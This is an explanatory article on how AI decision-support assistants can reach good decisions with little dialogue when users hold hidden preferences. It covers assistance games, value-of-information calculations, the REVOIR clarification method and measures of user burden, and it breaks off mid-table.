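# Efficient communication between decision-support assistants and users whose preferences they cannot observe

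## What is the problem when the assistant has the facts and the user has the preferences?

A decision-support assistant is a program that helps a person choose among options such as flights, flats, restaurants or meeting times. Older assistants used forms and filters, while many are now language models that converse with the user. Both kinds can search far more options than a person would read, but neither can look up what the person wants. The assistant has to learn this from the user, who in turn has to learn from the assistant which options are available. This exchange takes time and effort, so a good assistant reaches a good decision with little communication.

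*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a small version of the problem. An assistant has a database of 39 restaurants, bars, cafés, parks, shops, museums and landmarks in a city, with each one's location, price range and features such as outdoor seating, live music or vegetarian options. A traveller wants to visit three of them and has ten preferences. These always include one about the budget and one about travelling less, and another might be to see at least one museum.

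On its own, the assistant could pick three cheap places close together, but it wouldn't know whether this traveller would hate them. The traveller wants vegetarian food, some live music and nothing touristy, but can't name a single place. So they have to talk, and the obvious plan is for one to tell the other everything.

To share all its facts, the assistant would have to read out five features for each of 39 sites, then the distances between 741 pairs of sites. If it instead listed every possible plan of three sites, there would be 9,139 plans, and a traveller who spent five seconds on each would need almost thirteen hours. Both lists would be longer for a real city, which has many more than 39 places to go.

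The traveller's ten preferences are easy to list, but a complete account of them has to include how much each matters relative to the others, and people are bad at judging this. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes the classical method, in which an analyst asks the user about a long series of trade-offs, such as whether they would take 30 square metres an hour from the centre or 20 square metres five minutes away. Correct answers yield a precise model, but without training, even professionals give incomplete and inconsistent answers. Lin and colleagues built this weakness into their task by showing the user preferences only in words, from strongly negative to strongly positive, instead of numbers.

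Users also do not know which of their preferences matter, because that depends on the options. A shopper who asks Viappiani and colleagues' imagined computer store for a cheap laptop with a long battery life is shown several similar three-kilogram machines, and may never think to mention weight. Direct questions can make things worse. In another of their examples, a student wants a cheap, unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, and the best match is a studio. A program asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference among these, but she answers "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, and the program no longer ranks the studio first.

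Travel agents face the same gap. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine agents. One agent described clients who want to see the Maldives in four days, unaware that the flights would take up much of that time. One traveller admitted, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Some preferences may not exist yet when the conversation starts. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture, which builds values, rather than archaeology, which uncovers them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, start from the related observation that people's written requests rule out plans they would gladly accept.

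### The formal definition

Lin and colleagues call this kind of conversation a decision-oriented dialogue. The parties hold different information and share one score, which depends on the decision they reach.

The definition begins with a world W, which stays fixed while the parties talk. In the travel case, W is a graph with a point for each site and a line between each pair of sites, labeled with the travel time. Each party *i* has a partial observation Oᵢ of the situation. The assistant's observation is the database, and the user's is the list of worded preferences. Each party also has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next message based on the party's observation and all the messages so far. Most messages are in plain language, but a party can also send a formal message to propose, accept or reject a decision. The conversation ends when everyone else accepts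 a proposal.

A decision W′ is a part of the graph that obeys the rules of the task, here three sites and the legs between them. Its score R is the sum of the weights of its sites *v* and its legs *e*:

R(W′) = Σ w(v) + Σ w(e)

Each weight comes from features:

w(v) = θ · φ(v) and w(e) = θ · φ(e)

Here φ(v) is a list of numbers that describes the site. For example, one entry might be 1 if the site has live music and 0 if it doesn't. The preference vector θ is a list of the same length, with each entry measuring how much this user values the corresponding feature. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

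Suppose a traveller values outdoor seating at 4, live music at 2, a touristy place at −3, and every ten minutes of travel at −1. A café with outdoor seating is then worth 4, a bar with outdoor seating and live music is worth 6, and a touristy tower is worth −3. A plan with all three and thirty minutes of travel scores 4 + 6 − 3 − 3 = 4. If the assistant replaces the tower with a second café that has outdoor seating but adds twenty minutes of travel, the plan scores 4 + 6 + 4 − 5 = 9.

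Calculating a site's weight requires multiplying its φ by θ. The assistant has every φ and the user has θ, so neither can work out the weight of even one site alone.

Talking has a price as well. The parties' full objective is to maximise

R(W′) − Σ C(mₜ)

where C(mₜ) is the communication cost of message number *t*, in time or effort. If every message costs 0.5, a plan worth 9 after six messages nets 6, and beats a plan worth 10 after twelve messages, which nets 4. The definition leaves open how to price a message. To compare easy games with hard ones, Lin and colleagues rescale R so that the worst possible plan gets a decision score of 0 and the best gets 1.

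The definition assumes that both parties know the rules and the form of the score, and lack only the numbers that go into it. It also assumes that θ exists from the first message and never changes, which is hard to reconcile with what Payne and colleagues describe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people often construct their preferences over time, and their task partly relaxes this assumption by showing the user the score of each proposal the assistant makes and where the points came from. This imitates a person who knows how they feel about a plan once they see it, but could not have named the reason beforehand.

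### Planning with hidden information

The definition is based on a standard model of action under uncertainty, the *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an actor sees the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, which depends only on the previous state and the action. In a POMDP, the actor gets only clues about the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it with every clue.

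Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) applied this model to an assistant that asks about the user's preferences. The hidden state is what the user wants, and asking questions doesn't change it. The clues are the user's answers, which may be wrong. Each question carries a penalty, and the process ends when the assistant makes a decision.

A conversation, however, has two actors who get different clues. The traveller may wonder why the assistant has not mentioned museums, while the assistant may wonder why the traveller has not asked about them. Lin and colleagues therefore class their problem as a decentralised POMDP, which is far harder to solve than a problem with one actor. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that with two or more actors and a limited number of steps the problem is NEXP-complete, which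 means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. Boutilier's version avoids this difficulty by treating the user as a source of noisy answers with known error rates rather than as someone with a strategy.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) kept the human as a full actor and still arrived at an easier problem. Its model is a form of what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. Both know in advance how likely each value of θ is, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The human teaches and the robot learns because their shared reward is larger when the robot has a good idea of θ, not because a rule requires it.

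Teaching an assistant one's preferences can require choosing a slightly worse option. In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that reads this as an expert's choice concludes that θ is above one half. If it considers all those values equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the human has little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 on the first move to show the robot this. Similarly, a traveller may explain at length what is wrong with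 a restaurant she will never visit so that the assistant can learn her preferences.

The game is easier to solve than a general decentralised POMDP because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with a single actor. In at least one best pair, both policies depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. They add that the reduced problem may still be very hard. Using the best pair also requires the human and robot to agree on their policies beforehand, which a traveller and a new assistant cannot do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version, in which the human sees a new θ each round and both sides learn near-optimal policies as they play.

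The travel case does not quite fit the 2016 definition of an assistance game, in which both parties see the state of the world, because the traveller cannot see the database. The assistant therefore needs to plan around what the user believes about the options, as well as its own belief about the user's preferences, θ. For example, a user who thinks the city has no good parks will not ask for one.

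### How many answers does a decision take?

There are 39 × 38 × 37 / 6 = 9,139 ways to choose three sites out of 39. Suppose any of them could be the user's favourite and the user answers only yes or no. With *k* answers, the assistant can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities, which is 8,192 for 13 answers and 16,384 for 14. So whatever questions the assistant picks, for some users it will need at least 14 answers before it can be sure of the favourite. If the order of the visits also matters, with a route and its reverse counting as one, there are 27,417 plans and the minimum rises to 15.

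The assistant needs that many answers to be certain of finding the single best set, but few travellers need that certainty. Suppose a user would accept any of their top 91 sets, about the best one per cent, and tastes vary so much that each set suits only one user in a hundred. Six answers can lead to at most 64 different proposals, so they can suit at most 64 users in a hundred. Seven answers might be enough, so the minimum is half what it was.

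The assistant does not need to know all of θ either. Even if it already knew which ten features the user's preferences concerned, four possible strengths for each would make 1,048,576 profiles, which would take 20 yes/no answers to tell apart. But there are only 9,139 sets to choose from, so each set is the favourite of more than a hundred profiles on average. A question that only separates profiles with the same favourite does not help the assistant choose. Boutilier makes the general point that preferences about outcomes that cannot happen have no bearing on the decision, and that others affect it too little to be worth asking about. For example, if no site within the budget has live music, the traveller does not need to mention loving it.

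Plain language also carries more information than a yes or a no. A traveller who says "Somewhere good for the kids, and nothing touristy" tells the assistant about two features, and also that these two came to mind first. The pairs of people Lin and colleagues recruited for the travel task averaged nine messages per conversation and about 90 per cent of the possible score.

All of this assumes that the worth of a plan is the sum of the worth of its features. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, showed how much communication can be needed without that assumption. They studied two parties who divide L indivisible items between them. Each party privately knows what every bundle of items is worth to them, and the aim is to find the division with the highest total worth. If bundles can have any worth, as long as an extra item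 never lowers it, then any procedure that always finds the best division must, in the worst case, transmit at least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, one for every non-empty bundle. That is as many as one party would send by listing all their values, and for 30 items it is more than a billion. The proof assumes that both parties follow the procedure honestly, so the result doesn't depend on haggling or deceit.

Accepting less than the best possible total value barely helps in that setting. The two parties can guarantee at least half of that total by giving all the items to whoever values the full set more. To guarantee any larger share, they must exchange, in the worst case, a number of bits that still grows exponentially with the number of items. For 30 items, that is at least 155 million bits.

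Both of Nisan and Segal's parties have preferences, whereas a travel assistant has none of its own. Their result still applies if we treat the second party's values as costs. The user then knows what every bundle is worth, the assistant knows what every bundle costs, and they want the bundle whose worth most exceeds its cost. Package deals, where the price of a combination is not the sum of the prices of its parts, come close to this. The problem is difficult because the information is split between the two, since a user who also had the price list could find the best bundle alone and name it in a single message.

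When a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, describing the user's preferences takes L numbers instead of 2ᴸ − 1. For 30 items, that means 30 numbers instead of about a billion. The preference vector θ can reduce the count further because the same features recur across sites. If a traveller could put a number on each of ten features, the assistant could score 39 sites and 9,139 sets.

Real tastes fall somewhere in between. A second museum is usually worth less than the first, and a traveller who wants "at least one museum" may get nothing from another. Nisan and Segal showed that even when each further item adds the same or less value, finding the exact optimum can still require exponential communication. But a simple procedure secures at least half the best total by giving each item in turn to whoever gains most from it, and each party reports only one number per item. This is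 fairly good news for a travel assistant. It can learn an exception like the museum rule with a question or two, and the communication needed grows exponentially only when any combination of sites might have its own special value.

Structure in the user's preferences saves effort only if the assistant picks questions that exploit it. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) studies the case where the user says which of two objects ranks higher. If any order is possible, ranking 39 sites takes at least 154 such comparisons in the worst case. If the sites correspond to points in a *d*-dimensional space, and distances in that space reproduce the ranking, an assistant can use earlier answers to choose each comparison. The number of comparisons it needs for a typical ranking of *n* objects then grows only like *d* log *n*. An assistant that chose pairs at random would need almost all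 of the 741 possible pairs of sites.

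## How can an assistant work out what a question is worth?

An assistant that would need 14 yes-or-no answers to be sure of a traveller's favourite plan should seldom ask for all of them. After each answer, it can act on what it has learned or ask another question. To choose, it has to estimate how much the next answer would improve the decision and compare that with the burden on the user of answering.

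Suppose a user needs a flight and only two are left to consider. Flight A is fast and expensive, and flight B is slow and cheap. From the conversation so far, the assistant believes with probability 0.6 that the user cares most about time, and with probability 0.4 that it is price. The decision scores are:

| | User cares most about time (0.6) | User cares most about price (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 10 | 2 |
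| Flight B | 4 | 8 |

If the assistant books without asking, A has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and B has 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6, so it books A. If it first asks whether time or price matters more and gets a truthful answer, it can book A for users who say "time" and B for users who say "price", which raises the expected score to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The question is worth the difference, 2.4, and the assistant should ask if the burden of answering, measured on the same scale, is less than that. The gain comes entirely from users who say "price", because the assistant would have booked A for the others anyway.

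Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the general method for people who can gather more data before they decide. For each possible answer, work out what one would then believe, which option would then be best, and what score to expect from it. Average these scores over the possible answers, and subtract the score of the best option today. In symbols, let b(θ) be the probability that the user's preferences are θ, and R(a, θ) the score of option *a* for such a user. The best the assistant can expect without asking is

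V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) R(a, θ)

and the value of information of a question *q* with possible answers *y* is

VOI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b | y) − V(b)

Here p(y) is the probability of hearing answer *y*, and b | y is the belief after hearing it, which comes from Bayes' rule:

b(θ | y) = p(y | θ) b(θ) / p(y)

The assistant needs Bayes' rule when answers can be wrong. Suppose users name their true priority only 80 per cent of the time. The assistant hears "time" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. That answer raises its belief in time to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, so it books A with an expected score of 8.86. It hears "price" with probability 0.44. That answer lowers its belief in time to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, so it books B with an expected score of 6.91. Weighted by their probabilities, these scores average 8.0, so the question is worth 1.2, half as much as before. If answers were right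 only 60 per cent of the time, the question would be worth nothing, because hearing "price" would lower the belief in time only to 0.5, where the two flights are equally good.

A free answer never has a negative value if the assistant's probabilities are correct. *Sequential Decisions* states a stronger result, a basic theorem of expected utility: if a free observation might change the decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now. In the flight example, if *p* is the probability the assistant gives to time, A is worth 2 + 8p and B is worth 8 − 4p, so the value of the better flight plotted against *p* forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. An answer moves *p* up or down, but on average it stays at 0.6. The average of two points on a V is never below the V, and it is above the V when the points are on different arms, meaning that the answers lead to different bookings.

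Ronald Howard proposed another measure in 1967, the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the answer. In the flight example, where costs are subtracted directly from the score, the buying price is also 2.4. The two measures can rank information differently for people who dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two departments that have the same cautious attitude to money. For some levels of caution, one department's information gives the larger rise in expected utility, but the other's has the higher buying price. An assistant that has to divide a few questions among several decisions for a cautious user could face the same conflict.

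### When to stop asking

The simplest rule is to repeat the calculation after every answer and stop when no available question is worth more than it costs. Asking a truthful question that costs *c* yields 10p + 8(1 − p) − c, which beats booking either flight only when *p* lies between c/6 and 1 − c/6. If a question costs 1, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 83 per cent sure of the user's priority. If it costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 92 per cent. If it costs more than 3, the assistant should never ask.

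*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this kind of reasoning to office software. A program called LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. To find the threshold between acting and doing nothing, Horvitz draws the expected utility of each as a line and finds where the lines cross, just as the lines for flights A and B cross at 0.5. When LookOut could not tell which day a message meant, it still helped by showing the user the whole week.

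Many language-model assistants follow a cruder rule and ask until their confidence passes a fixed level, but the right level depends on the stakes. If every score in the flight example were ten times as large, an assistant that loses 1 from its score for each question should keep asking until it is 98 per cent sure instead of 83. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared fixed levels with the full calculation. In one task, a model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In others, it predicted which of three flights a user would choose, or shopped from a vague request. The model estimated its own belief, predicted the answers to each candidate question, and estimated its belief again after each predicted answer.

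This method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing tasks and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, while the runner-up, which always asked five questions, scored 3.65. The best fixed confidence level fell from 0.9 when the penalty was low to 0.5 when it was 0.10.

The calculation did worse than an alternative, though, at the two highest penalties per question. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. This could not happen on average with correct probabilities, since the assistant asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. The estimates must have been wrong, and Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

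### Information that changes nothing

Other methods choose the question that most reduces the assistant's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The information gain of a question is the entropy of the assistant's belief before asking minus the average entropy after the answer. If the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible preferences, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A truthful answer to a question about time and price reduces this to zero, so the question has an information gain of 0.97 bits.

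Now suppose the assistant also thinks the user is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat. The user will choose the seat at check-in, and both flights have plenty of each. Asking about the seat would gain one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can. But the assistant would book A whatever the user answered, so the question has zero value. An assistant that maximised information gain would still ask about the seat first.

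Information gain also doesn't reflect the stakes. Multiplying every score by ten raises the value of the time-or-price question from 2.4 to 24, but its information gain stays at 0.97 bits. The two measures also discount unreliable answers differently. If the answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the question has half its original value, but its information gain falls to 0.27 bits, little more than a quarter of the original.

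### Letting the user correct mistakes

So far a wrong booking has been final. Suppose instead that the user can have the assistant change it, losing *k* points to the time and annoyance. If the assistant books A without asking, it scores 10 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 the user objects and it switches to B for a score of 8 − *k*. The expected score is 9.2 − 0.4*k*, compared with 9.2 − *c* for asking first, so acting first is better whenever 0.4*k* is less than *c*. If a question takes 1 point off the score, asking is better only when a correction takes off more than 2.5, because only four in ten users have to make a correction, while all of them would have to answer the question.

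This assumes that users notice mistakes and can undo them. If they notice only half of the wrong bookings, acting first yields 8.0 even when corrections are free, and asking is better if it costs less than 1.2. If a correction costs more than 6, as it might with a non-refundable ticket, the user is better off keeping the wrong flight, and the question is again worth 2.4.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that combines questions and corrections. CLIPR asks a few questions at the start, turns the answers into short rules such as "Always serve drinks cold", and begins making decisions, which the user accepts or rejects. It considers another question only when its recent accuracy drops well below its past average, and it adopts a revised rule only if the revision does no worse on decisions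 the user has already judged. Across three datasets, it matched or beat the alternatives, with up to 96 per cent fewer calls to a language model than methods that learn from continual feedback. In a user study, 30 participants rated it as less effort than those methods. However, the reduction in calls depends on the user reacting to every decision, and in the dataset experiments the answer key supplied those reactions without any user effort.

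### REVOIR: estimating the value in plain language

The flight example comes with two possible priorities, two options and all the probabilities. A person who types a request supplies none of these. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced a program in September 2026 that gets them from a language model during the conversation, without any training. The program, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant has a fixed model of how the user replies. In its question-answering form, it takes these steps at each turn:

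1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes up to five candidate intents, each a sentence about what the user might mean.
2. The model rates from 0 to 10 how well each candidate fits what the user has said. REVOIR scales the ratings to add up to 1 and uses them as its belief.
3. The model drafts the reply it would give now and scores the draft against each candidate. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user, is the value of acting.
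4. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one it plays the user once per candidate intent and writes the answer that such a user would give. REVOIR updates its belief after each simulated answer, drafts a new reply and scores it. The average, minus the cost of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it and starts again after the answer. Otherwise it sends its reply.

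When the user can make corrections, REVOIR adds the expected gain after a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent, which again gives 0.4 in the flight example.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested the program on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or a television version. One language model played a user with a particular meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages over a word limit incurred a penalty that grew with length, so the program could interrupt the user with a short question without any penalty.

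The main rivals were ReAct, a common prompt that has the model write down a thought and then either ask or answer, and REIGN, a copy of REVOIR that pursues information gain. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and no chance for the user to correct the answer, the results included these:

| Method | Questions asked | Score | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | not reported |
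| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 2.6 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 73.9 |
| REIGN, tightest word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | not reported |
| REIGN, loosest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | not reported |
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 10.6 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 21.5 |

The differences in score are small, partly because there was little room to improve, since an agent that saw the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. REVOIR's advantage is mostly that it asks fewer questions. At the tightest limit, it came within 0.004 of ReAct's score with half as many. REIGN came close to REVOIR's score when both used the larger GPT-5.4-mini, as did a method that asked until its belief was concentrated enough, but these two methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

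Whether even two questions are worthwhile depends on the user. At the tightest limit, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions and gained 0.042 over an immediate answer, or about 0.022 per question. A user who would give up more than that to avoid each question would be better off with the immediate answer.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct answers. At the loosest limit, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, while the other methods needed more exchanges in total than before. At the tightest limit, where REVOIR had asked only 1.9 questions without corrections, its total rose to 2.2 questions and corrections combined.

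The second test, ADAPT, was a text simulation of a home with more than 230 objects, where an assistant makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR the preference lists of some of the simulated users as examples, and it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. It satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users whose lists it had been given and 56 per cent for new users, with about two questions per task. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 and 43 per cent, with nearly ten questions. An assistant that always asked put about 22 questions to each user and satisfied 51 to 52 per cent. REVOIR's result for new users is the fairer one, because its examples included the correct lists for the other users.

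### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning for longer did not help a model work out when to ask. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its scores improved only a little and unevenly. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions at any level, and almost none when the user could make corrections. These are small models, so stronger ones may behave differently.

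Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided questions differently, by covering several possible meanings in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed four productions with the actors in each. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than every interactive method that used the same model, including REVOIR. The scoring did not penalise length, so an answer could cover every meaning without losing points for being long.

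The value of a question depends on the alternatives to asking. If there were a flight C that scored 8 with either kind of user, the assistant could book it without asking, and the time-or-price question would be worth 1.2 instead of 2.4. A long answer that covers every meaning is a similar option, except that the user has to read it all.

### Where the estimates go wrong

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, valuing each question as if the assistant had to act straight after the answer. It can therefore miss the value of asking questions in combination. Suppose the assistant can't ask about time and price directly, but can ask whether the trip is for work and whether someone is meeting the user at the airport. Each answer points to the user's true priority 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Neither question is worth anything alone, because one answer can lower the belief in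 time only to 0.5, which isn't low enough to make B better than A. If both answers point to price, however, the belief falls to 0.4 and B beats A by 1.2. This happens 24 per cent of the time, so the pair is worth 0.29, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead never asks the first question.

Something like this may have happened in the breakfast task, where REVOIR stopped after about two questions even though the penalty for each was equivalent to only 0.05 percentage points of satisfied preferences. An agent that knew the user's preferences from the start satisfied 65.5 per cent, so there was more to gain. Poor guesses about what the user might want would also make REVOIR stop early, and the results do not separate the two causes. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, since five questions and five candidate intents already require 25 simulated answers per turn and a second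 step would require 625.

A wrong model of the user can make asking harmful. If an assistant believes every answer but the user answers at random, it expects 9.2 and gets 6.2, which is worse than the 6.8 it would have had without asking. To test this weakness, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user reply to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but still had the highest score with both Llama models when its answer was final. This was a mild test, because such replies only withhold information. A wrong answer is more dangerous because it misleads the assistant, as with the student who says "apartment" because she wants an unfurnished place.

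The simulated user was also harder to please than people. Human judges read logged conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected. None of these conversations involved a live user, and a program that relies on corrections may get fewer from real users.

The calculation can also undervalue questions about concerns missing from the candidate intents. If the user wants to avoid a night flight and none of the candidates includes that preference, every simulated user is indifferent to night flights, and a question about them appears worthless. *Value of information four examples*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the general problem that the calculation assumes a complete and unbiased model, while in a choice such as a career, listing the options is probably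 harder than picking one. REVOIR proposes new candidates after each answer, so it can include the missing concern if the user brings it up.

On the breakfast task, REVOIR did best when it gave each single preference its own probability. When it instead assigned probabilities to complete lists of preferences, and had no examples from other users, it satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent, about the same as ReAct. With examples, the complete lists reached 48 to 50 per cent. The value-of-information calculation was the same for single preferences and complete lists, so a good part of REVOIR's success on this task came from how it represented its belief.

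This simulation takes computing time. In the table above, REVOIR at its tightest limit used four times as many tokens as ReAct to avoid about two questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do not count this computation because they consider it marginal next to the user's effort. That is reasonable for a trip that costs hundreds of pounds but less so for a trivia question. The user may also have to wait longer for each message.

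### The case for information gain

REIGN's results are better than the seat example suggests. When users could correct answers, its best score with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.577, compared with 0.569 for REVOIR, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with REVOIR's 3.6. REVOIR does better overall if the burden of each exchange on the user is counted as a loss of more than about 0.002 points of score. If questions are very little trouble for the user, or the decision matters a lot, information gain can be the better way to choose questions.

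Pursuing information gain also requires less information and computation. The assistant needs only its belief and the likely answers, whereas REVOIR has to draft and score a reply for every simulated answer, and its scores come from a language model that may judge badly. What the assistant learns may also be useful later. The seat preference, which does not affect this booking, could affect the next one.

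The strongest argument for information gain concerns long conversations. An assistant that has to identify one of 100 equally likely animals, half of them mammals, has a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly. After "Is it a mammal?" the chance is 2 per cent, whatever the answer. After "Is it a cat?" it is also 2 per cent on average, because a "yes" identifies the animal and a "no" leaves 99. The two questions therefore have the same value one step ahead, but the first gains 1 bit of information and the second only 0.08 bits. If every question splits the remaining animals as evenly as possible, seven questions are enough to identify the animal. The two hints about the flight are a smaller example. The first is worth nothing by itself but gains 0.03 bits, so an assistant that pursued information gain would have a reason to ask for it. Information gain can therefore be a better basis for choosing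 questions than a one-step estimate of value while a decision is still several answers away, but the assistant needs the value of information to decide when to stop.

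## What does a turn cost the user, and how is efficiency scored?

The stopping rules above require a penalty for each question, and the flight examples used assumed values, such as 0.5 or 1 point of the decision score. A real assistant can count its questions or the words in them, but it also needs to know how much decision quality the user would give up to avoid one more question or word. Both the unit and the size of the penalty can change which of two assistants looks better.

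Suppose two assistants find the same flight for the same user. One asks six short questions in separate messages and then briefly proposes the flight. The other asks all its questions in one long message and, after the user replies, proposes the flight with a long explanation.

| | Six short questions | One long message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that ask something | 6 | 1 |
| Words the user reads | 120 | 360 |
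| Words the user types | 18 | 40 |
| Seconds of reading and typing | 57 | 150 |

The times assume that the user reads four words a second and takes a second and a half to type one. The long message is better if we count messages, and worse if we count words or seconds. But these times leave out interruptions. If the assistant searches for a minute between messages and the user turns to other work, the user also needs time to come back to the conversation for each question. If that takes more than about 19 seconds per question, the long message takes less time overall. Someone who has sat down to plan a holiday may want the short questions, while someone in the middle of a working day may want the long message.

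The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan divided the costs of conversation into composing what one says, taking in what the other says, and repairing misunderstandings. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, turned this into a formula for conversations with language models:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × assistant's tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The assistant's tokens count for half because people read faster than they write. Repairs have no separate term because they already make the conversation longer. If every word were one token, the six short questions would come to 78 and the long message to 220.

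Tokens are easy to count, but a token count doesn't measure whether a question was necessary. "What is your order number?" uses just as many tokens if the user already gave the number two messages earlier as it does if they didn't.

### Questions that are not worth asking

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, built a measure that charges extra for such questions. In one of their examples, an assistant asks a customer to confirm the only order they have, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Each has asked once, but the customer would hardly call the two questions equal. Their user-attention cost for a question is

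1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is a readability score from 0 to 20 for how clear, short and easy to answer the message is. The value score v runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant cannot look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. A language model gives both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Questions that company policy requires, such as identity checks, cost 0 units.

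Every message costs between 1 and 3 units, so the long message in the flight example would cost at most 3 and the six short questions at least 6, regardless of content. An assistant could exploit this by packing questions together. Assistants did this only a little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When limited to one message, they averaged 2.1 questions in that message, compared with 1.9 per message without a limit.

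To test the measure, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each pair, or called them the same. Half the pairs had equal numbers of questions and similar lengths but differed in cost by at least half a unit. In these pairs, excluding ties, the annotators chose the higher-cost conversation as more tiring 75.0 per cent of the time. The value score alone matched their choices 73.6 per cent of the time. Reading effort alone matched 57.3 per cent and the number of words in the questions 56.7 per cent, neither clearly better than chance. So questions not worth asking seem to tire people more than long ones. However, the paired conversations differed much more in question value than in reading effort, which made an effect of reading effort hard to detect.

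Among the other 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators nearly always said the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome ones. But they judged it more tiring overall in only 62.5 per cent of their answers, so a conversation can evidently be tiring for reasons other than its questions. Both annotators were judging transcripts, and someone who has to answer the questions may feel differently.

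Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions an assistant could ask. Eight language models handled shop orders, airline bookings, phone support and vague shopping requests for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per conversation and earned 49.4 of 100 possible points. Limits had these effects:

| Limit on questions | Fall in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
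|---|---|---|---|
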